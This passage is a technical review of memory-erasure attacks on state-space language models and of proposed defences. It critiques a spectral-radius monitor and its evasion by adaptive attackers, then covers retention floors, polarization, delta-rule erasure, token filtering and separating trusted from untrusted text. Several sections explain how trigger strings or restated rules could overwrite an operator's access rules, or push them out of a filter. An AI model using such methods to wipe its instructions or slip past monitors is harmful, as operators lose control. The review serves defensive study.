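Accuracy on 100 prompts fell from 100% to 0% with a cap of 0.99 in every layer, and to 2% with the same cap in only one layer. Bonetto concludes that low ρ causes the loss of reasoning ability.

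A shorter memory can hardly explain such a collapse. Suppose a number in the state normally keeps 99.9% of its value per token. The cap lowers that to 99%, so after 100 tokens 37% of the old value remains instead of 90%. When only one layer is capped, the other 23 decay as before. In the recall experiment, accuracy was also above 80% whenever ρ was 0.95 or higher. Bonetto explains the conflict by saying that a cap on every layer and token differs from natural variation in ρ, but that can't explain the single-layer result.

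The cap should also have been inactive most of the time if ordinary text has an average ρ of 0.98, or 0.91 as in the detector trials. A software error seems more likely than a real effect of forgetting. Running the same code with a target above the model's natural ρ would test for such an error, because the transition would not change and accuracy should stay at 100%.

The remaining evidence that ρ controls memory is its correlation of 0.49 with recall accuracy, which would explain about 24% of the variation. A separate regression with three measures based on ρ explained only 2%. A sudden jump in accuracy at a critical ρ wouldn't necessarily make a linear model explain almost nothing, although Bonetto argues that it would. If the data are evenly spread and the jump is in the middle, a straight line explains 75% of the variation.

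### What the detector picks up

The table gives Bonetto's results from detector trials on Mamba-130M. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, recall is the share of attacks that cause an alarm, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. An adaptive attacker is one who knows about the monitor and tries to avoid it.

| Monitor | Attacker | Precision | Recall | Ordinary prompts flagged | F1 |
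|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Not adaptive | 54.9% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 0.619 |
| One layer | Adaptive | 48.4% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 0.370 |
| 24 layers | Not adaptive | 94.0% | 98.0% | 6.0% | 0.961 |
| 24 layers | Adaptive | 94.1% | 96.0% | 6.0% | 0.950 |
| 24 layers | Strongest adaptive attacker tested | 88.9% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 0.842 |

The single-layer monitor is close to useless, since it flags 70% of attacks and 67% of ordinary prompts. Half of the prompts were attacks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 0.667, higher than this monitor's 0.619. Bonetto found similar scores for Mamba-1.4B (0.591) and Mamba-2.8B (0.650) and concludes that detection doesn't get worse as models grow, but detection was already so poor that it had little room to get worse.

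The attacks in these scaling tests were texts with shuffled words, and the ordinary prompts came from Wikipedia. The mean ρ of the two groups differed by less than 0.001 at every model size, and in the two smaller models it was slightly higher for the attacks. According to Bonetto's theory, the shuffled texts should not have made the models forget anything.

The headline score of 0.961 probably comes from the same kind of prompt, because Bonetto says the scaling tests used the main trial's protocol. This would explain how a classifier can do so well when the mean ρ is almost the same in both groups. In deeper layers, a token's step size depends on its context, so scrambled word order can change the pattern across layers without causing memory loss, and the classifier may simply be detecting odd text.

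A control experiment on GPT-2, a Transformer, supports this suspicion. Detectors based on GPT-2's internal activity separated the attacks from ordinary prompts perfectly, but so did a detector that used only the words. Bonetto attributes this to the wording of the prompts and draws no conclusion about architecture from the test. The same caution should apply to the main result. An obvious check would be to measure how often the monitor flags harmless but unusual text, such as tables, program code or a shuffled shopping list.

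Comparisons with simpler detectors don't help, because the reported numbers are inconsistent. Bonetto reports 42% precision and 31% recall for a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. With 250 attacks and 250 ordinary prompts, that means about 78 correct alarms and 107 false ones, so the filter flagged 43% of ordinary prompts, but the paper lists 2%. It would also be strange for such a filter to do this badly on shuffled words.

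Bonetto doesn't describe separate training data for the 24-layer classifier, whose results cover all 500 prompts in the trial. If the classifier was trained on some of those prompts, 0.961 is an overestimate.

For the adaptive trials, the paper reports detection scores but not how far the attacks lowered the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the 20% of attacks that the monitor missed would have done any harm. The trial against the strongest attacker used 200 prompts, so the 80% recall has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. An attacker with more time might also evade the monitor more often.

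Attackers' strings may be harder to recognise than Bonetto suggests. He measured how far various strings lowered ρ in Mamba-1.4B and how well a detector based on words alone could identify them, and concludes that attackers must choose between damage and stealth. But for the most damaging group, the strings became harder to detect as they did more damage. As the fall in ρ grew from 0.08 to 0.56, the detector's chance of ranking an attack above an ordinary text fell from 91% to 70% (guessing would give 50%).

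Even if the main result holds up, false alarms would be a problem. Bonetto's cost estimate assumes a service with a million requests a day. At a false-positive rate of 6%, the service would block about 60,000 legitimate requests daily. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine.

### Transfer to larger and hybrid models

Bonetto also tested 50 attack prompts made for Mamba-130M against a monitor calibrated for Mamba-2.8B. The monitor blocked 36 of them (72%), which he interprets as a first sign of robustness across model sizes. But the single-layer monitor for Mamba-2.8B also flags 72% of ordinary Wikipedia text. If this was the monitor in the transfer test, it flagged attacks no more often than ordinary text.

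The hybrid test used Zamba2-2.7B, which combines Mamba-2 blocks with shared attention layers. Bonetto inserted attack strings made for Mamba-130M into 125 prompts and compared these prompts with 125 ordinary ones. The mean ρ was 0.256 with the strings and 0.294 without them. A threshold of 0.271 gave an F1 score of 0.891.

This difference is larger than the one in the shuffled-word tests, and it suggests that the strings have a measurable effect in another architecture. But Bonetto calls the threshold optimal, and if he chose it on the same 250 prompts, the score is inflated. He also doesn't report whether Zamba2 forgot anything, and its attention layers may have made up for any loss.

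The values are surprisingly low. If the slowest-decaying number in a layer kept only 29% of its value per token on ordinary text, less than 1% would remain after four tokens, and the recurrent layers would be almost useless as memory. Bonetto suggests that Zamba2 relies on attention for long-range memory. A simpler explanation is that he averaged over many heads, some with short memories and some with long ones. Such an average is not the spectral radius, and it could fall even if the heads with long memories were unaffected.

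### Running cost and independent checks

Monitoring all 24 layers slows generation by about 15%. On a consumer graphics card, 32 sequences of 100 tokens took 402 milliseconds with the monitor and 350 without it. The calculation is simple, so better software could probably reduce the delay.

Other proposals for monitoring the state are at an earlier stage. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, suggests measuring the entropy of the hidden state (how widely its values vary) over the last 64 samples and sounding an alarm when it rises too far. The monitor is designed to detect long passages of dense, unpredictable text that fill up the state, rather than short triggers that speed up its decay. Parmar predicts that it would catch at least 90% of such attacks with at most 12% false alarms, but lists the results as pending.

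The entropy formula takes the logarithm of a covariance matrix's determinant, which is zero when there are fewer samples than numbers in the state. With 64 samples and thousands of numbers in each layer, the formula would always return minus infinity, so the monitor would have to examine small groups of numbers separately. In a pilot test of the underlying attack, Parmar found no effect, which he attributes to using a substitute model without input-dependent gates.

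SpectralGuard appears to have no independent replication, no published review, and no later version that corrects the horizon. Neither Parmar nor the September 2026 version of the paper by Le Mercier and colleagues cites it. Bonetto lists nine authors for that paper, but it has three, and only Le Mercier is among the nine. Mamba-130M is public and small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so anyone could start a replication by checking whether it really solves 61.3% of GSM8K problems without an attack.

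## Changing the gates to limit forgetting

Unlike a monitor, a gate that can't forget quickly wouldn't have to detect an attack while it is happening. It would meet the retention guarantee described earlier, that at least a share κ of the old state survives any L tokens, if it kept at least κ^(1/L) of the state at every token. To preserve half of the state through any six tokens, it would have to keep at least 89% at each one.

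The drawback of limiting forgetting is that a model also needs to forget. This drawback may be smaller than it seems, because a model can ignore filler by storing almost none of it, which leaves little to erase. It needs fast erasure only for material that was worth storing but has since become useless, such as the previous document or an outdated value.

### A number that never decays

Wang and colleagues, who proved the recency theorem, also proposed a remedy called polarization. In each Mamba channel, they fix the retention factor of one state number at 1 and that of another at 0. The model learns the other retention factors.

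The state number with retention fixed at 1 is meant to counter recency, since nothing stored in it decays. The one with retention fixed at 0 addresses over-smoothing, in which the vectors for different tokens become increasingly alike as they pass through the layers. A state number that averages over a long stretch of text changes little from one token to the next, and stacking many such layers blurs the differences further. A number with retention 0 holds only the current token, so it can't blur that token with earlier ones.

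Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce both very high and very low retention factors in the same channel. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between each channel's largest and smallest retention factors and found that it was below 0.5 in over 60% of channels.

Polarization adds two fixed entries to A, 0 and −1000. The 0 entry gives a decay factor of exp(0) = 1 at any step size Δ. The −1000 entry gives a factor of roughly 0 unless Δ is tiny. It keeps less than 0.005% of the old value at Δ = 0.01, but 37% at Δ = 0.001.

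They tested the idea on associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs and then must return the value for a given key. The test sequences had 1,024 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fixed retention factors | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 | 72.1 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 | 71.6 |
| 1 only | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 83.6 |
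| 0 only | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 | 72.1 |
| 0 only | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 | 83.2 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 93.4 |

In the two-layer model, the whole gain comes from the number fixed at 1. The number fixed at 0 helps only in the deeper model, as the over-smoothing explanation predicts. The best result comes from a four-layer model with both fixed numbers. The table has no four-layer model with only the number fixed at 1, so it doesn't show how much of the final gain depends on the number fixed at 0.

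Polarization has been tested only for its effect on accuracy. The experiments in which noise in an image's last pixels ruined Mamba's accuracy used unpolarized models. Repeating them with polarized models would be the most direct test available of whether a protected number helps under attack, and it would take little compute because the models had three layers and 32 features.

There are reasons to expect only partial protection. With a retention factor of 1, the state number becomes a running total:

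h_t = h_{t−1} + Δ_t b_t

where b_t is what the token writes, before scaling by the step size. An attacker can't shrink this total, but can add to it. Suppose an access rule has contributed 1. A trigger token with Δ = 3 and b = 1 raises the total to 4, and one with b = −1 lowers it to −2. The layer reads only the total, so it can't tell which part came from the rule. Across many channels the rule might still leave a recognisable pattern, unless the attacker writes to the same channels.

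Ordinary text causes the same trouble more slowly. If 10,000 filler tokens each add or subtract 0.01 at random, their combined contribution is typically about 1, as large as the rule's. If they all have the same sign, it is 100. Protecting the number also removes the stability guarantees described earlier, because two runs that start with different totals never converge. Wang and colleagues themselves say that keeping retention factors below 1 is critical for numerical stability on long texts. Sequences of 1,024 tokens are too short to show whether polarization causes problems at those lengths.

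### Floors on retention

A less extreme measure is to set a floor on retention, so that the state still decays but no token can make it decay faster than a set rate. If each token preserves at least a fraction ρ_min of the state, then L tokens preserve at least ρ_min^L of it, whoever wrote them.

| Least share kept per token | Left after 6 tokens | Left after 50 | Left after 1,000 | Tokens needed to clear a finished document to under 5% |
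|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.8% | less than a trillionth | less than a trillionth | 6 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.5% | less than a trillionth | 29 |
| 0.99 | 94% | 61% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 99.4% | 95% | 37% | 2,995 |

A floor of 0.55 gives almost no protection against a six-token trigger. A floor of 0.9 stops that trigger from removing more than about half of the state, but a 50-token trigger, which is only a short paragraph, still removes almost all of it. The last column shows the drawback of a high floor, which is that the model also keeps old content it no longer needs. With a floor of 0.99, a model that starts on a new document still has 61% of the previous one in its state 50 tokens later.

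Some existing models already have such floors. De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, describe a recurrent layer with the retention factor

a_t = a^(8 r_t), where r_t = σ(W x_t + b) and a = σ(Λ)

The token controls r_t, which lies between 0 and 1, while Λ is a learned weight fixed after training. The retention factor therefore never falls below a^8. At the start of training, a^8 is spread evenly between 0.9 and 0.999, so six tokens would leave between 53% and 99.4% of each number.

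Training can then lower the floor. The floor is the eighth power of a, so reducing a from 0.987 to 0.9 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.43. But anyone with the weights can calculate the floor for every channel without running the model, which makes a certificate of retention much simpler to compute for one such layer than for a Mamba layer.

De and colleagues designed their gate to skip uninformative inputs and so remember for longer. They point out that Mamba's gate can reset the state completely, while theirs tends to keep the state and can't fully discard the past. How much it must keep depends on the parameter Λ. They present this as a modelling choice, and they test accuracy and speed, not resistance to attacks.

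Results for Hawk, a purely recurrent model, suggest that a model can do without fast resets on many tasks. Hawk solved selective copying perfectly, though it learned the task much more slowly than a Transformer. With 3 billion parameters, it averaged 59.5% on six standard benchmarks, compared with a reported 58.5% for a Mamba of the same size trained on twice as much text. The training data differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the floor's effect on performance.

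Slow decay didn't give Hawk good recall, however. The 7-billion-parameter version looked up numbers reasonably well in very short phone books but failed as the books grew, which De and colleagues attributed to its small fixed-size state. Griffin, the hybrid version, adds attention over the latest 1,024 tokens. It solved the task perfectly when the book fitted in that window and got worse beyond it. This windowed attention is a weaker backup than attention over the whole text, because an attacker can push a rule out of the window by writing more.

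The floor in Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, differs by layer. Their model, HGRN, computes the retention factor in layer k as

λ_t = γ_k + (1 − γ_k) μ_t

Here μ_t is an ordinary sigmoid gate that depends on the token, and γ_k is a learned floor that is the same for every token. The floor is zero in the first layer and rises with each layer, but stays below 1. If it rose in equal steps through six layers, the top floor would be 5/6, and six tokens could still remove about two-thirds of the top layer's state and all of the first layer's.

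Qin and colleagues wanted the lower layers to handle nearby words and the upper layers to handle distant ones. They also wanted to keep the gates away from the flat ends of the sigmoid, where gradients vanish and training stalls. *HGRN2* (2024), which describes a successor, gives the same reason for adding a floor. Neither explanation involves security.

HGRN's ablations show what the floor and the input-dependent gate each contribute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

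| Gate | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|
| Input-dependent, with floors that rise by layer | 24.14 |
| Input-dependent, with floors that fall by layer | 24.63 |
| Input-dependent, no floor | 24.71 |
| Floor only, so forgetting ignores the input | 27.70 |

A floor thus slightly improves performance in this test, while removing the token's influence over forgetting altogether substantially worsens it. The floor mattered much more on a set of long-sequence tasks, where it raised the average score from 51.5% to 86.9%. Much of that gap comes from two tasks on which the model without a floor has no score. On the other four, the floor raised the average from 77.0% to 82.8%.

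These floors were learned to suit the training data, and Qin and colleagues report the gates' typical values rather than the floors. The median retention factor in the top layer was 0.98, but an attacker cares about the minimum. A developer who wanted security would have to set the floor deliberately and measure perplexity again.

A floor also makes the gate less sensitive to small perturbations. In HGRN's formula, the steepest possible slope is (1 − γ_k)/4 instead of 1/4, so with a floor of 0.9, the same small change to a token alters the retention factor by at most a tenth as much. This benefit, too, follows from the formula and hasn't been measured under attack.

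Capping Mamba's step size Δ would set a minimum retention per token, but that minimum would differ across the numbers in its state. A cap of 0.105 guarantees 90% retention per token for a number whose entry in A is −1. If the entry is −16, the cap guarantees only 18.5%, and six tokens could erase practically everything. Protected facts would therefore have to be stored in the numbers that decay slowly.

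### What gets written still matters

Two layers that keep the same share of the old state can still differ in how much an attacker can add. In one example, the retention factor is 0.9 and six tokens each write 1 to a state that started at 1.

| Layer | Old part left | New part added |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN, which scales new input by 1 − λ_t | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Griffin, which scales it by √(1 − a_t²) | 0.53 | 2.04 |

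In Griffin's layer, the new material outweighs the old nearly four to one, even though the floor has worked as intended. Griffin's square root is a sensible way to keep the overall size of the state steady when inputs vary at random, but an attacker's inputs can all point the same way. HGRN's rule is safer because the more of the old state a token keeps, the less it can write. But HGRN's inputs have no upper limit, so a defence would also need to bound their size.

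A result from Le Mercier and colleagues suggests that this gap isn't minor. They found that Mamba's scores on RoBench-25 were lower when the vector that the 29th block passes on just after the trigger was larger (a correlation of −0.97 across the triggers). When they searched for strings that made this vector as large as possible, the best one lowered accuracy to about 56%, which is lower than with six of their seven plain-language triggers.

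So an attack can succeed when its search targets large activations in the middle of the network, without explicitly trying to erase anything. Le Mercier and colleagues treat the large activations as the second stage of a process that starts with overwriting. They acknowledge that isolating the cause would require holding the input fixed and rescaling that one vector. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the damage a limit on forgetting would prevent.

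### Erasing in one direction

A floor on the gate slows the forgetting of everything the layer holds. The delta rule instead removes only what is stored under one key before writing a new value there. Qin and colleagues describe it as an earlier fix for linear attention's inability to discard irrelevant information. It too was meant to improve accuracy.

In Gated DeltaNet, as set out earlier, the old table is multiplied by

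α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

where α_t fades everything and β_t sets how much to remove along the key k_t. If both equal 1, and the cosine between the attacker's key and a stored fact's key is c, the share of the fact's old value that survives is 1 − c².

| Cosine between the attacker's key and the fact's key | Old value left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Repeating the same token doesn't help the attacker, because the first copy has already removed everything stored along that key. Clearing the whole table takes at least as many tokens as a key has dimensions. If keys have 128 dimensions, six tokens leave at least 122 directions untouched. An attacker who picked six perpendicular keys at random would remove less than 5% of a given fact on average.

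An attacker who knows which rule to target needs only one piece of text whose keys closely match the rule's. Text that restates the rule with a different ending, such as a sentence giving a new list of approved addresses, would probably produce such keys and overwrite the rule. The layer should also overwrite stored content in this way when a user corrects a fact. The gate can't distinguish the two cases, so directional erasure protects the rest of the memory much better than it protects the targeted rule.

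The factor α_t undoes most of this protection. If one token can push α_t to 0.05, it shrinks everything stored in the table by 95%, whatever the token's key, and nothing in the formula prevents this. A more robust design would keep α_t above a high minimum and leave most of the forgetting to β_t. This design is inferred from the formulas and has not been tested as a defence.

RWKV-7, the architecture introduced by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, shows why a floor on the decay alone wouldn't be enough. According to *SANE* (2026), its transition is

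diag(w_t) − κ_tᵀ (κ_t ⊙ a_t)

where κ_t is a row vector of length 1 that marks the direction to erase, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of the decay w_t and of the removal strength a_t all lie between 0 and 1. That range by itself allows a decay close to zero, so any higher floor has to come from how the model computes w_t.

Even if every entry of w_t is at least 0.55, one token can completely erase a fact stored along κ_t. When all entries of w_t equal w and all entries of a_t equal a, the layer multiplies whatever it holds along κ_t by w − a, which is zero if both are 0.55. The layer keeps 55% of what it holds in perpendicular directions, but six such tokens would reduce that to 2.8%. A useful guarantee for this family of models would have to cover the whole transition.

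### Training the gate and filtering tokens

A developer could also leave the architecture alone and train the gates to forget less, most simply by adding a penalty for large step sizes to the training loss. This makes large steps rarer on text that resembles the training data, but an attacker can search for strings unlike that data, on which the steps may still be large. A hard maximum on step size applies to every string, so it is the better choice for security even if a penalty reduces accuracy less.

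The closest tested example is Zubić and Scaramuzza's stability penalty, which they tried on corrupted inputs but not on attacks against memory. The penalty applies to steps that create energy. Wiping the state creates none, so the penalty would not discourage a trigger that only erases.

Another option is to insert triggers into training documents and train the model to answer questions about what came before them. Similar adversarial training has made models more robust to small changes in images, but an S4 model that learned to withstand one attack on handwritten digits failed almost completely against another. Using this training against triggers is still only a proposal. A fair test would use kinds of trigger that were not in the training data, and would also check whether the model still resets properly when a document really ends. Le Mercier and colleagues favour monitoring the model's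 activations, which requires no adversarial training.

Filtering tokens is easier to add to an existing model. The method from Ye and colleagues, which makes the long-memory channels skip unimportant tokens, also helps hybrids. On 16,000-token texts, it raised the average RULER score of Zamba2-1.2B from 5.9% to 29.3%. It slowed prompt processing by 12% at 32,000 tokens and by 6% at 192,000. These tests measured only accuracy and speed.

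LongMamba, the earlier filter that Ye and colleagues improved on, discards tokens with small step sizes and keeps those with large ones. This prevents slow decay over a long text, but the filter would keep a trigger that erases the state, because such a trigger has large step sizes. To work as a defence, a filter would have to select tokens differently.

The newer method ranks tokens by how much weight they receive from the last 32 tokens of the prompt, and it always keeps those 32. If an attacker's text comes last, the attacker influences the ranking. In the worst case, the filter could rank the operator's rules so low that it never writes them to the long-memory channels. An operator could avoid this by always keeping the trusted tokens and using only trusted text to rank the rest.

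### Separating trusted and untrusted text

Gates and filters that process only the text cannot determine for certain whether a reset is legitimate. The operator often knows more, because the software that builds the prompt can record which parts came from a web page. The operator could use this record to allow fast forgetting only on trusted text. The designs below are based on how the gates work, and none of the experiments cited here tested them.

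The simplest version sets every retention factor to 1 while the model reads untrusted text and leaves the writing unchanged. If h is the state after the operator's rules, P the product of the document's transitions and w everything the document writes, the layer normally ends with

P h + w

With the protection, the state ends as h + w′, where w′ is the document's contribution without decay. The attacker can no longer shrink h, but w′ is a running total, so a long document could still swamp the rules, just as it could swamp a polarized number. The protection would also produce states unlike those in training, which could reduce accuracy on harmless documents.

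Saving the state avoids that problem. An operator could copy the state after the model reads the rules, let the model read the document and write a short summary, then restore the copy and feed in only the summary. In a purely recurrent model, the copy takes the same space regardless of the text's length. In a hybrid, the operator would also have to cut the attention cache back to the same point.

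An attacker may still have influenced the summary, and it could carry planted instructions. But the operator can limit its length, which makes a floor much more useful. A floor of 0.99 guarantees practically nothing over a web page of 5,000 tokens, but over a summary of at most 50 tokens it guarantees that 61% of the old state survives. Summarizing requires an extra pass for each document and loses any detail that the summary leaves out.

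A model could instead keep two states, one that only trusted text can update and one for everything else, and read from both. Unlike a reminder in the prompt, this would preserve the rules themselves. It would probably need retraining, because existing layers were trained to read from a single state. It would also have to handle text that is only partly trusted, such as a user's message that quotes an email. Even if the rules were preserved perfectly, the model could still follow an instruction in the document, so separate states would address forgetting but not prompt injection in general.
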